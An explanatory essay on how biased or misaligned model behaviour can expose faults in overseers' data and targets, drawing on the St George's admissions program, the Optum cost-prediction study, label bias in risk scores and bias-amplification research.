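# Misaligned Models as Evidence of Flaws in Their Overseers' Data

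## What it means for a trained model to expose a fault in its overseers' data

A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer. Its overseers are the people who choose those examples and decide what counts as a right answer, along with the organisation they work for. Researchers call a model misaligned when it does something other than what its overseers want, and they often look for the cause inside the model. But sometimes the model has reproduced its examples accurately and the fault lies in the examples or the practice that produced them, so the model's bad behaviour is evidence about its overseers.

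### The admissions program at St George's

A well-documented early case comes from St George's Hospital Medical School in London. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, its vice-dean and an admissions assessor, set out to automate the first reading of applications. That reading mattered a great deal, because the assessors rejected three-quarters of applicants on the written form alone and about 70% of those interviewed received an offer, according to Oscar Schwartz's *Untold History of AI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2019). Franglen studied how the assessors chose and wrote a program to mimic them, hoping to save labour and remove inconsistencies between assessors. In 1979 the program and the panel both scored that year's applicants, and they agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program did all of the initial screening.

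In December 1986 two senior lecturers at the school, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke and the clinical pharmacologist Joe Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych* (2026), the university's tribute, records that the pair had already published evidence of racial and sexual discrimination in selection across London's medical schools. The commission found that the program classed applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surnames and places of birth, because the application form did not ask about race. The program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and it deducted an average of three points from women. The commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination and estimated that as many as 60 of some 2,000 applicants a year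 may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school later offered places to three people it had turned down.

*A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988) in the *British Medical Journal*, drew attention to the 90 to 95% figure. Franglen had analysed the staff's choices and then modified the program until its scores tracked the panel's. Lowry and Macpherson took this to mean that the program added no bias of its own and was "merely reflecting" the bias already in the system.

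They were probably right, but the figure alone is not enough to show it. If it means the share of matching decisions, as Schwartz takes it, the program and the panel still disagreed on 100 to 200 of every 2,000 applicants. That is more than the 60 whom the program may have wronged, so in principle all of the discrimination could have occurred in cases where the two disagreed. The origin of the rules is better evidence. When an internal review noticed that the program gave weight to names and birthplaces, Franglen answered that those rules came from data on previous admissions. Selectors elsewhere also gave weight to names. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, a 1995 analysis, found that a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, and that minority applicants fared significantly worse at 12 of 28 British medical schools, although the disadvantage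 had shrunk since 1986.

Franglen adjusted his program by hand, though later accounts often get this wrong. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, has the hospital "training" an algorithm. In the modern sense, training is automatic. A computer repeatedly compares the model's outputs with the recorded answers and adjusts the model's internal numbers to shrink the difference. Franglen, one of the assessors whose habits the program copied, wrote the penalty for a foreign name himself, as a rule that anyone with the code could read. Nobody has to write such a rule into a trained model. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) argues that an algorithm can inherit the prejudices of earlier decision makers from the data alone, and that its overseers may sincerely not know. Both kinds of program are fitted to a record of past decisions, so an investigator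 can reason back from either kind to the people who made those decisions.

### From goal to behaviour

The chain in that reasoning starts with the intended goal, which is whatever the overseers want the model to predict or do, whether or not anyone recorded it. The target, or label, comes next and is the recorded quantity that training pushes the model to match. The overseers then collect data, train a model on them and put it to use. The model's behaviour is what it does with real cases. At St George's, the goal, or at least the one the school would have stated, was to find the applicants best suited to medicine. The target was the panel's grading. The data were application forms with the gradings attached, and the behaviour was a list of people to interview.

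The link from goal to target can fail if the overseers pick a quantity that differs from what they care about. The panel's grading was a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something hard to measure, and it also reflected anything else the assessors weighed. The link from target to data can fail if records are wrong, missing or selectively kept. If St George's had chosen later success as a doctor as its target, it would have known that outcome only for the people it admitted. The link from data to model can fail if the chosen kind of model is too crude for the pattern in the data, or if training settles on a poor fit. The last link, use, can fail if people use or interpret a system in ways that do not suit it. Suresh and Guttag (2019) call this deployment bias in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, which lays out a similar pipeline. Many staff at St George's had no idea what the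 program contained, and those who knew did not report the bias.

After a language model has learned to continue text, developers who want to turn it into a chatbot typically show human raters two or more responses to the same request and record which one each rater chose. They use these preference data to train a second model, the reward model, which scores any response by predicting how much raters would like it. Then they train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. A habit among the raters, such as favoring long answers, can therefore pass into the reward model and from there into the chatbot.

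For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics or programming, developers often use a grader instead. A grader scores the model's outputs, and can be a test, an answer key, a set of rules or another model. Developers can use it in training or in a later evaluation. If an answer key used in training contains a mistake, the model is rewarded for giving the wrong answer.

### Three kinds of error

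A *specification error* is a gap between the target or reward that a model received and the goal its overseers had in mind. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes an example from 1995. A team that included Rich Caruana used hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit. One program trained on the records produced the rule that asthma lowers a patient's risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the records did have a lower risk, because doctors often sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment saved many of them. But the doctors wanted to know who would be in danger if everyone received the same care, and the records showed only who died under the care they actually got. Doctors who used the predictions to decide admissions would have sent asthmatics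 home.

The deaths were counted correctly, and Tal stresses that this sort of gap persists even when every label is correct. The mismatch arose because the doctors treated asthmatics well. A specification error is evidence about the choice of target. It doesn't show whether the practice behind the data was also bad, which it was at St George's but not in the pneumonia wards. An American health algorithm that predicted patients' costs instead of their illness had the same kind of error.

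A *coverage error* arises when the data are too sparse, noisy or selectively recorded to represent the target properly for some cases or groups. Doctors in the United States typically diagnose skin cancer later in Black patients than in white ones, so a collection of biopsy results may include few early-stage samples from Black patients. A model trained on it has few examples from which to learn what early cancer looks like on dark skin. The same dataset can also have a mismatch in the target, which Tal uses this example to show, because decision makers want the diagnosis that a patient would have received if doctors were equally reliable for everyone.

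A *model error* is a gap between what the model does and what its data and target support. Suppose ample, accurate records show that an illness is most dangerous for infants and the very old. A model that can only fit a straight line to age and risk will get one of those groups badly wrong, even with better records.

A little arithmetic shows how the errors combine. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) divides the error that arises in learning into three distances, which it calls approximation, estimation and optimisation error. The gap between goal and target can go in front of them. For a single case, let *g* be the value that the overseers intend, *t* the true value of the target, *b* the best answer that the chosen kind of model could ever give, *d* the best it could give after learning from the data at hand, and *m* the answer it does give. Then:

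*g* − *m* = (*g* − *t*) + (*t* − *b*) + (*b* − *d*) + (*d* − *m*)

The first bracket is specification error. The second and fourth, approximation and optimisation, are model error. The third, estimation, is mostly coverage error, but the distinction is not sharp. A very flexible model can memorise the quirks of a small dataset, and then the engineers who chose it share responsibility with whoever gathered too little data. Each bracket can be positive or negative, so errors can cancel. If a panel marks women too low and a crude model happens to mark them too high, the final scores look fair even though the panel's marks are still too low.

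Fairness research makes similar distinctions under different names. *ECHO* (2025), a framework for anticipating harms from AI, uses *measurement bias* for labels or inputs that capture a concept poorly, *representation bias* for data that leave out part of the population, and *algorithmic bias* for uneven errors that come from the model's design. These correspond roughly to specification, coverage and model error. *Leveraging Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2024) also treats measurement and representation separately, and counts errors in the target variable under measurement.

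*Historical bias* is harder to classify. It is the inequality that remains in the data even when the sampling is flawless, because the world the data describe is unequal. If the overseers did not want to reproduce that inequality, it is a specification error. If they did, no link in the chain has failed, and the model exposes their goal rather than a mistake in carrying it out.

### What a program shows that single decisions hide

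An assessor can nearly always find something on the form to justify rejecting an applicant. At St George's the first screening turned away about 1,500 of every 2,000 applicants, and the commission estimated that at most 60 of those rejections, or 4%, were due to sex or racial origin. Nobody reading one rejected application could have told whether it was among them. The bias was also hard to see in the overall numbers. About 12% of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, so a simple headcount made St George's look like one of the fairer schools.

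The program gave investigators firmer evidence because it applied the same rules to everyone. A few points off a single score would have meant little, but the program made the same deduction for every foreign name, which amounted to a policy.

An investigator can also test a model on altered cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes two ways to do this. In one, the tester removes the information that ought to matter, such as an applicant's exam grades, and checks how well the model still performs. If performance hardly drops, the model must be relying on something else, though the test does not show what. In the other, the tester changes only a suspect cue, such as the surname. If performance drops sharply, the model was relying on the surname, but this test can identify only cues that the tester already suspects.

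Testers can also rerun a program on the same applications, even decades later, whereas a panel's members change from year to year and can't read a form afresh once they have seen it. (Chatbot answers usually vary at random, so a tester has to repeat each question many times and compare the averages.) For these reasons, some scholars argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect.

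None of these tests shows where a pattern came from. A trained admissions model might take three points off every woman's score for different reasons. The panel may have marked women down in the past. The records may include so few women that a handful of weak applications set the pattern. Or the model may be too simple to distinguish being a woman from something correlated with it in the data, such as having applied in a year with unusually strict marking. The score is the same in all three cases, but only the first is evidence of the panel's attitude to women. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) similarly notes that poor sampling can create correlations between a sensitive characteristic and other variables that look very much like those left by historical bias. Telling these causes apart takes evidence from outside the model, such as the panel's own marks and the make-up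 of the records, or a second model of a different kind trained on the same data. This was easier at St George's than it usually is today, because people could read the rules and ask their author where they came from.

### Wrongly specified and wrongly learned objectives

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend, distinguish two failures that overlap with these three errors. In the first, which is the same as specification error, the objective is wrong, so the result is bad even though the model pursues what it was given. In the second, often called goal misgeneralisation, the objective is right but the model learns a different one.

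A wrongly learned objective can also be evidence about the overseers' data, since the fault is not always the model's alone. Suppose a program earns a reward for reaching the exit of a maze, and every training maze has a green lamp over the exit. The reward is exactly right, but the program may learn to head for green lamps, and nobody will notice until a maze has its lamp somewhere else. This is a coverage error, because the overseers supplied only mazes in which the lamp and the exit coincided. If they had supplied plenty of mazes that separated the two and the program had still gone to the lamp, the fault would be model error.

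The AI Incident Database, in *Incident 43*, files the St George's program under "Specification", its category for systems whose behaviour did not match the true intentions of a designer or operator. Whether that label fits depends on whose intentions count. Franglen wanted a program that made the same choices as the assessors, and by his own test he got one. It was misaligned only if the goal was the fair selection that the assessors were supposed to carry out.

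## Testing whether the model hit its target and missed the goal

Franglen's comparison with the panel could show whether his program had hit its target, but not whether the panel's choices were a good target for a medical school. To judge that, he would have needed evidence about the applicants that did not come from the panel. An investigator with both kinds of evidence can distinguish a model that failed to learn its target from one whose overseers gave it the wrong target.

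### Splitting the error

The sum in the previous section had four brackets, but an investigator who has only a model's scores and some records can work with two. Let *x* stand for everything the model knows about a case, *f*(*x*) for its score, *Y* for the recorded target and *Y*∗ for the quantity the overseers intended. E[*Y* | *x*] is the average of *Y* among all cases with inputs *x*, so no prediction from those inputs can do better on average. Then:

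*f*(*x*) − E[*Y*∗ | *x*] = (*f*(*x*) − E[*Y* | *x*]) + (E[*Y* | *x*] − E[*Y*∗ | *x*])

The left side is positive when the score is too high. The first bracket on the right is model error, which also includes coverage error if the model saw too few cases of some kind to learn their true average. The second bracket is specification error. Because it is an average, mistakes in the target add to it when they run in one direction but not when they cancel out among similar cases.

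In an invented example, a city housing office wants to send inspectors to the apartment blocks with the most faults. It has no count of faults, so it trains a model to predict how many faults tenants will report in a year. Tenants in North Block report nearly every fault, but many in South Block have stopped reporting them because nobody came the last time they complained.

| Invented figures | North Block | South Block |
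|---|---|---|
| Model's score | 10 | 10 |
| Average faults reported (target) | 9 | 9 |
| Average faults present (goal) | 10 | 15 |
| Model error | +1 | +1 |
| Specification error | −1 | −6 |
| Total error | 0 | −5 |

The two blocks get the same score although South Block has 50% more faults. North Block's score is correct only because two errors cancel. If engineers improved the model until it scored both blocks at 9, the total error would grow by one fault in each block. The office can find the +1 in its own complaints log, but it has to send someone to South Block to count the faults to find the −6.

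An investigator can turn this into a procedure:

1. State the goal in words, and write down how the target differs from it.
2. Take cases from different groups that received the same score, and compare them on the target. A gap here points to model error or coverage error.
3. Compare the same cases on a better measure of the goal. If they matched on the target and differ here, suspect the target.
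4. Train new models on other targets, with the same data, inputs and method. If the gap shrinks, the choice of target was causing it.

Step 2 is a check of calibration, which means agreement between predicted and actual values among cases that received the same score.

### An algorithm that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, did all of this for an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for care-management programs. These programs give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The paper does not name the developer, but Wyden (2024), in a statement to the US Senate Finance Committee, identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million people in the United States each year. Outside researchers can usually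 see only what a commercial algorithm does, but this team also had its inputs, its target and the patients' later medical records.

The team worked with a large academic hospital to study its primary care patients from 2013 to 2015. The main sample was 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as white, all insured and observed over about 100,000 patient-years. The hospital automatically marked patients for enrolment if their scores were above the 97th percentile. It referred those above the 55th to their doctors, who considered whether the program would help them.

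The stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, on the assumption that the neediest would benefit most. Insurance databases don't measure need directly, so the developer trained the algorithm to predict each patient's total medical costs in the coming year. The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race.

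The algorithm predicted its target, cost, well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost an average of $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The scores slightly underpredicted costs for Black patients, who cost 3 to 4% more than white patients with the same scores.

The gap in illness was much larger. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26% more active chronic conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. Diagnoses depend partly on doctors, so the team also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia. The team calculated from earlier studies that the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in mortality.

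Both results can be true because the hospital's Black patients received less care for the same illness. Their care cost $1,801 a year less than that of white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and $1,144 less than that of white patients with the same specific illnesses. Less of the money spent on them went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. A model that predicts cost accurately will therefore tend to give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick white patient.

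The scores are evidence that the developer chose cost as the target and that the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. They do not show why it spent less, but Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons. Poor patients may struggle to get transport or time off work even when they are insured, doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients have historical reasons to distrust the system. The paper cites a randomised trial in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when their doctor was also Black, which suggests that part of the gap comes from how doctors and patients interact.

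Even if saving money was the real goal, predicting total cost could still have been a specification error. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programs aim partly to save money, but they point out that care management does not reduce costs overall. It mainly prevents crises that put people in hospital, and it increases spending on things like primary care. An overseer who cared only about money would therefore have had reason to predict *avoidable* costs, meaning those from emergency visits and hospital stays.

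The team then tried that target and two others. They trained three new models in the same way, without race as an input, and tested them on the third of the data they had kept out of training. The table shows what the 3% of patients each model ranked highest accounted for.

| Target | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Share of the group who were Black |
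|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on its own target, but the differences were modest. The models trained on total costs and on chronic conditions predicted avoidable costs almost equally well. The share of Black patients, however, nearly doubled from one model to another. The models used the same data, inputs and method, so the choice of target must have caused that difference.

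The bigger number in the paper's abstract comes from a simulation. The team replaced healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of the group above the cutoff from 17.7% to 46.5%. In his slides *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, co-author Sendhil Mullainathan gives 36.1% for what appears to be the same exercise. The simulation also relied on which illnesses patients turned out to have, information no model would have in advance. The retrained models are a better guide to what changing the target would achieve.

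Doctors could in principle have corrected the scores, since they saw information from their referred patients' records. Of the patients who entered the program, 19.2% were Black. Picking patients at random from those with similar scores would have produced 18.3%, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Picking the patients with the most predicted illness from each band of scores would have produced 26.9%. Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but on these figures they may have corrected none of it.

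### What became of the repair

After the team contacted the manufacturer, the company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the model's inputs and training process but replaced its target with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. That is a large gain from one change, although the test favoured the new target because it counted illnesses and the new target included health.

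Optum publicly thanked the researchers but called their conclusion "misleading", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. PBS's *Racially-biased medical algorithm prioritizes white patients over black patients* reported that the company was working with the researchers on a correction. Fox 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm* reported that New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it.

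The 2019 paper expressed hope that the improvements would go into a future version. Five years later, in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, Obermeyer (2024) told the Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. His testimony does not specify whether Optum's was one of them. He added that many developers still sold predictors of cost as predictors of "health needs". He proposed that public insurers such as Medicare pay only for tools whose developers state exactly what the tools predict, and that evaluators check those predictions on independent data, overall and for protected groups.

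At least one competitor reported passing a similar test. In *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, Rode and Leida (2020) examined two models sold by the consulting firm Milliman, which also predict cost. The study used Medicare records for 135,247 Black patients and an equal number of white patients of similar ages. Among patients in the top 3% of one model's scores, Black patients averaged 21.5 chronic conditions and white patients 21.7. When the study redrew the sample at random 10,000 times, the difference never exceeded 5%.

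They hypothesize that their models avoided the bias because the models do not use past costs as an input and make little use of codes for medical procedures. Their figures allow another explanation. Across the whole sample, Black and white patients had almost the same number of recorded conditions (9.4 and 9.3), but Black patients cost more, at $978 a month against $915. If Black patients in this population did not cost less than white patients for the same illness, then cost was a reasonable stand-in for need when comparing the two groups, whichever inputs the models used.

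### When nobody can observe the goal

Both studies compared patients on a better measure of need than cost, but neither could observe need itself. Rode and Leida counted conditions from insurance claims, and they acknowledge that their analysis misses unrecorded illnesses. If Black patients' claims lacked one in ten of the conditions that white patients' claims would have included, the true figure would be almost 24 rather than 21.5, and the models would fail the test.

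The same flaw makes the hospital study's finding stronger. If Black patients there had more undiagnosed illness, the real gap was wider than 4.8 to 3.8. In general, the gap an investigator sees between two groups is the gap in the goal plus any difference in the substitute's measurement error for each group. Even when investigators can't remove that difference, they can often make a case for its direction.

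Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, warn that health data measure both inputs and outcomes imperfectly. In one of their examples, colonoscopy and sinusitis helped a model predict recorded stroke, though neither is an obvious cause of stroke. The model had partly learned to predict who gets diagnosed, because a stroke enters the record only if the patient seeks care, a doctor investigates and someone writes down the diagnosis. People who go for a colonoscopy or see a doctor about their sinuses tend to use medical care, so any stroke they have is more likely to be recorded.

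A strange predictor like this is a useful warning when there is no better measure of the goal. It is only a warning, because something can predict an outcome well without causing it. Colonoscopy and stroke, for example, both become more common with age.

Later records sometimes show what the first record missed. Philip and Ozkaya (2024), in *Disparate Treatment and Outcomes in Emergency Departments*, studied strokes in Florida and found that doctors missed them roughly twice as often in Black patients as in others, mostly because they tested Black patients less. Philip and Ozkaya used later records to infer which patients had had strokes, including those the first doctor missed. They trained a model of stroke risk on this data, so that it depended less on who had been tested, and then compared doctors' testing decisions with its predictions. The method presumably still misses patients whose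 strokes left no trace in any later record.

Patients can also supply a better measure. Doctors grade arthritis of the knee from X-rays, and disadvantaged patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. One interpretation is that the extra pain comes from outside the knee. Mullainathan describes a model trained to predict patients' reported pain, rather than doctors' grades, from the X-rays. Its scores accounted for much of the difference in pain. Reported pain is an imperfect measure too, but the model's only input was the X-rays, so they must contain something relevant that the standard grade leaves out.

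Social scientists have long worked on measuring things they cannot observe, and *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies their methods to algorithms. It calls the thing to be measured, such as health need or a teacher's effectiveness, a *construct*. A measure should be reliable, which means it gives similar results on different occasions if the construct has not changed. The paper cites a New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience whom a model, using students' test scores, rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, though teaching ability rarely changes that fast.

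A measure should also be *valid*, meaning that it captures the right thing. Even a perfectly reliable measure can be invalid, and medical cost falls short in several ways. It lacks content validity because it reflects access to care as well as health. It lacks discriminant validity because it varies with race in a way that need does not. Only 18% of the patients the algorithm selected were Black, although one might have expected a larger share given the size of racial health disparities in the United States. Its predictive validity is also weak, since Black and white patients with the same predicted costs had different health. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same criteria to language models used as judges.

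Another common check, convergent validity, is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same construct. Jacobs and Wallach warn that such agreement can create false confidence. Two crime-risk scores that both treat arrests as crimes will probably agree with each other, and both will miss crimes that never led to an arrest. For step 3, an investigator should therefore look for a measure whose errors have a different source from the target's. Laboratory results are much more useful for checking medical costs than another insurer's costs would be, however closely the two sets of costs matched.

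### Why good calibration is not enough

A model can be well calibrated on its target without having learned it well, so calibration alone does not show that any remaining problem lies with the overseers. In the earlier example of the invented housing office, if the average block in the city reports nine faults a year, a model that gives every block a score of 9 is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing about individual blocks.

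In symbols, calibration requires only that the model errors average zero among cases with a given score *s*:

E[*f*(*x*) − E[*Y* | *x*] | *f*(*x*) = *s*] = 0

The errors on individual cases can still be large. Of the blocks that score 9, half might go on to report 4 faults and half 14. The model would be off by 5 faults on every one of those blocks and still pass, even if something in the inputs, such as the age of the boiler, could have told the two groups apart.

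Checking each group separately helps, but a group's average can still hide errors on individuals. One of the Milliman models predicted average costs to within 0.2% for both Black and white patients, but its typical error on an individual was larger for Black patients. The model may have been worse at using their claims, or their costs may have been harder for any model to predict from claims. Lenders face a similar problem when noisy credit files make scores less informative for some borrowers, even if the scores are right on average.

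An investigator should therefore also check how well the scores separate high values of the target from low ones in each group. Obermeyer and colleagues' own cost model did this fairly well overall, since the 3% of patients with the highest scores accounted for 16.5% of all costs. Training a different kind of model on the same data can also help. If the new model predicts the target much better, the old one had not learned all it could. The comparison can also show whether a model exaggerates a bias already in its data.

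Passing all these tests shows only that a model learned its target. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* that bias from a mismeasured proxy is harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. One reason is that developers normally test a model on new cases with the same type of label. If tenants in South Block stop reporting faults, the test data will also be missing those faults.

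### When extra inputs make predictions worse

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) shows that when a model's target differs systematically from the goal, an extra input can improve predictions of the target and make predictions of the goal worse. Developers therefore take a risk when they give a model every input they have, as they often do, on the assumption that useful inputs will improve its predictions and the model will ignore the rest.

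Their main example is the risk scores that American judges use when deciding whether to detain someone before trial. The court wants to know whether the person will commit a crime, but the data record only arrests. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood, that person has probably committed fewer crimes, because police catch a larger share of offences there. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is also less likely to offend in future, but may still be more likely to be arrested. In that case, a model given the neighbourhood will correctly predict a higher chance of arrest, which will mislead a judge who reads the score as the chance of a crime.

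The general result compares two predictions of the target. Let *f*₁ be the best prediction from some inputs *X*, and *f*₂ the best prediction from *X* together with an extra input *Z*. Suppose that *f*₂ is linear in *Z*, and that among cases with the same *X*, *Z* is positively correlated with the target and negatively correlated with the goal, or the reverse. Then:

E[(*f*₁ − *Y*∗)²] ≤ E[(*f*₂ − *Y*∗)²]

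The simpler prediction is at least as close to the goal. The squared error of any prediction *f* expands to E[*Y*∗²] + E[*f*²] − 2E[*Y*∗*f*]. Adding *Z* spreads the predictions out, which raises E[*f*²]. It can therefore reduce the error only if it also makes the predictions follow the goal more closely, which raises E[*Y*∗*f*]. When *Z* moves the predictions in the wrong direction, E[*Y*∗*f*] does not rise.

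The data can show how *Z* relates to the target, but its relation to the goal usually has to be assumed because nobody has recorded the goal. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested how much depends on that assumption, using 25,918 felony cases from a large US county. The rearrests were real, but the researchers had to simulate future offending. They trained one model on age and past arrests, and another on those plus whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. The simpler model predicted offending better when they assumed that people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and record, and worse when they assumed those people were sufficiently more likely to offend.

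Health data allow a firmer test because they include later illness as well as cost. The same researchers used a synthetic dataset, released by Obermeyer and colleagues, that mimics their patients' records. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 inputs and a smaller one with 128 that left out past costs and the patients' age, sex and race. At every program size, the smaller model identified more of the patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year. It also selected more Black patients.

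This gives some support to Rode and Leida's idea that leaving out past costs reduces bias, but the smaller model also lacked the demographic inputs, so the effect of removing costs alone is unclear. The result also means that overseers who cannot replace a poor target may still be able to reduce the harm by removing inputs. Obermeyer advised the Senate that buyers can judge an algorithm by its outputs without examining its inputs. That may be enough to detect a problem, but a developer trying to fix one has to examine the inputs too.

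The result does not apply when the target differs from the goal only by random noise unrelated to the inputs. The specification error is then the same for every case, and extra information improves predictions as usual. Overseers need some measurement of the goal to tell whether they are in this situation. If measuring it for everyone would cost too much, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest measuring it for a smaller group. The group may be too small to train a model on, but overseers can still use it to find which inputs make the predictions worse.

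## Ruling out faults that the model added itself

The health study isolated the effect of the target by retraining the model with only the target changed. Few investigators can do that, and the rest have to consider whether the model's design caused the behaviour. In *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, Hooker (2021) criticises the common belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. Engineers choose how large to make a model, how long to train it and whether to shrink it afterwards, and Hooker argues that some of these choices do more harm than others. An investigator who traces every fault to the data may therefore blame the wrong decision and perhaps the wrong people.

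### Exaggerated correlations

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, trained a model to describe photographs by naming the activity and the person doing it. Men did the cooking in 33% of the training photographs of cooking, but in only 16% of the model's descriptions of new ones, so the gap between women and men doubled from 34 percentage points to 68. Across 212 activities, the share of the gender more common in the training photographs rose by an average of 5 points, though fewer than half of the activities showed any increase.

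A model that must give one answer per case can exaggerate a correlation without having learned anything false. Suppose, to pick an arbitrary split, that the cook's gender is obvious in half of the photographs and impossible to make out in the rest. In the clear half, the model answers correctly and names a man 33% of the time. In the unclear half, it always guesses "woman", because that is right in two cases out of three. Men then make up 16.5% of its answers. An investigator can check for this by averaging the model's probabilities instead of counting its answers. If the probabilities average 33% for men but only 16% of the answers are men, the difference came from turning probabilities into single answers.

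The same step could explain part of a newer result. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reports on a logistic regression, a simple kind of model, trained on data associated with COMPAS. American courts use COMPAS, a commercial score, to estimate the risk of reoffending. The paper compares racial groups using a ratio where 100% means equal treatment. The ratio was 48% in the training data and 37% in the model's predictions, which the paper counts as a 20.58% increase in disparity.

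In *Directional Bias Amplification*, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) found flaws in the measure that Zhao and colleagues used. The measure ignores how common each group is to begin with, and it merges different kinds of exaggeration. A model might guess "woman" because it detects a kitchen, or guess "cooking" because it detects a woman. Their replacement counts the two separately.

*BRIDGE the Gap* (2026), which deals with automated scoring of students who are still learning English, adapts this idea. It subtracts the gap between groups in the data from the gap in the model's predictions. The remainder comes from the model's mistakes. If *FP* is the share of a group that the model wrongly scores high and *FN* the share it wrongly scores low, then:

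amplification = (*FP*fluent − *FP*learners) + (*FN*learners − *FN*fluent)

Suppose human markers give high scores to 50% of fluent speakers and 40% of learners. The model wrongly raises the scores of 6% of fluent speakers and 2% of learners from low to high, and wrongly lowers the scores of 2% of fluent speakers and 6% of learners from high to low. It therefore gives high scores to 54% of fluent speakers and 36% of learners, widening the gap from 10 points to 18. The markers cannot be responsible for the extra 8 points. Their employer may be responsible, because this pattern is typical when a dataset contains few learners. Ordinary training minimises the average error, and a small group contributes little to that average.

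The original 10 points may not be the markers' fault either, because the learners may have given weaker answers. Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) point out in *An Economic Perspective on Algorithmic Fairness* that a raw gap in predictions includes any real difference in the outcome, as well as errors in measurement and in the model.

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) built datasets with a correlation they could control, to find out when models exaggerate it. They sorted pictures of everyday objects into two arbitrary classes and inverted some, like photographic negatives. Inversion had nothing to do with the object, and the researchers chose how often it occurred in each class. In one version, they inverted 80% of one class and 20% of the other.

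The models consistently exaggerated partial correlations like this one, by an amount that depended on their design. Very small models exaggerated most, probably because inversion was easier to detect than the object. Exaggeration was also strong early in training and fell as the models learned to recognise the objects. When the models instead had to detect inversion, with the object as the misleading cue, they at first understated the correlation. Training on more pictures generally reduced the exaggeration, but very small training sets also produced little of it, presumably because the models barely learned the correlation.

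An investigator can use this by retraining a model at several sizes and stopping training at several points. The correlation in the data is the same each time, so any change in the gap comes from the model. The effects may differ in size for real groups, which are rarely as easy to recognise as a negative.

### Choosing the right data for comparison

An investigator can't tell whether a model exaggerates its data without knowing which data to compare it with. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, appears to exaggerate the link between occupation and gender when its pictures are compared with all the training pictures whose captions name the occupation. Many of those captions also state the person's gender, which the test prompts do not. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) shows that the exaggeration disappears when the comparison includes only captions without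 gender words. People presumably mention gender more often when it is unexpected, so the pictures whose captions omit it are more stereotyped.

The settings used to generate pictures can also change how often they show a bias. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, asked one version of Stable Diffusion for "a portrait photo of a lawyer" and varied only the number of steps it took to turn random noise into a picture. The share of pictures that matched the gender stereotype ranged from 94.9% to 98.7%, so pictures that broke the stereotype were almost four times as common at one setting as at another, without retraining. In a simpler test on coloured digits, the researchers knew the exact correlation in the training data. The pictures from a single trained model showed a weaker correlation than the data with few steps and a stronger one with many. An investigator should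 repeat a test at several settings before treating a generator's pictures as evidence about its dataset.

A small sample of the training data can also mislead. In *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, Soetan (2026) tested a language model trained on hospital notes. Soetan changed the race and gender in 98 sentences and measured the probability the model assigned to words such as "refused" and "agitated". Of the 32 significant differences, 21 ran opposite to the word frequencies in the notes. Soetan concludes that the model produced most of the bias itself.

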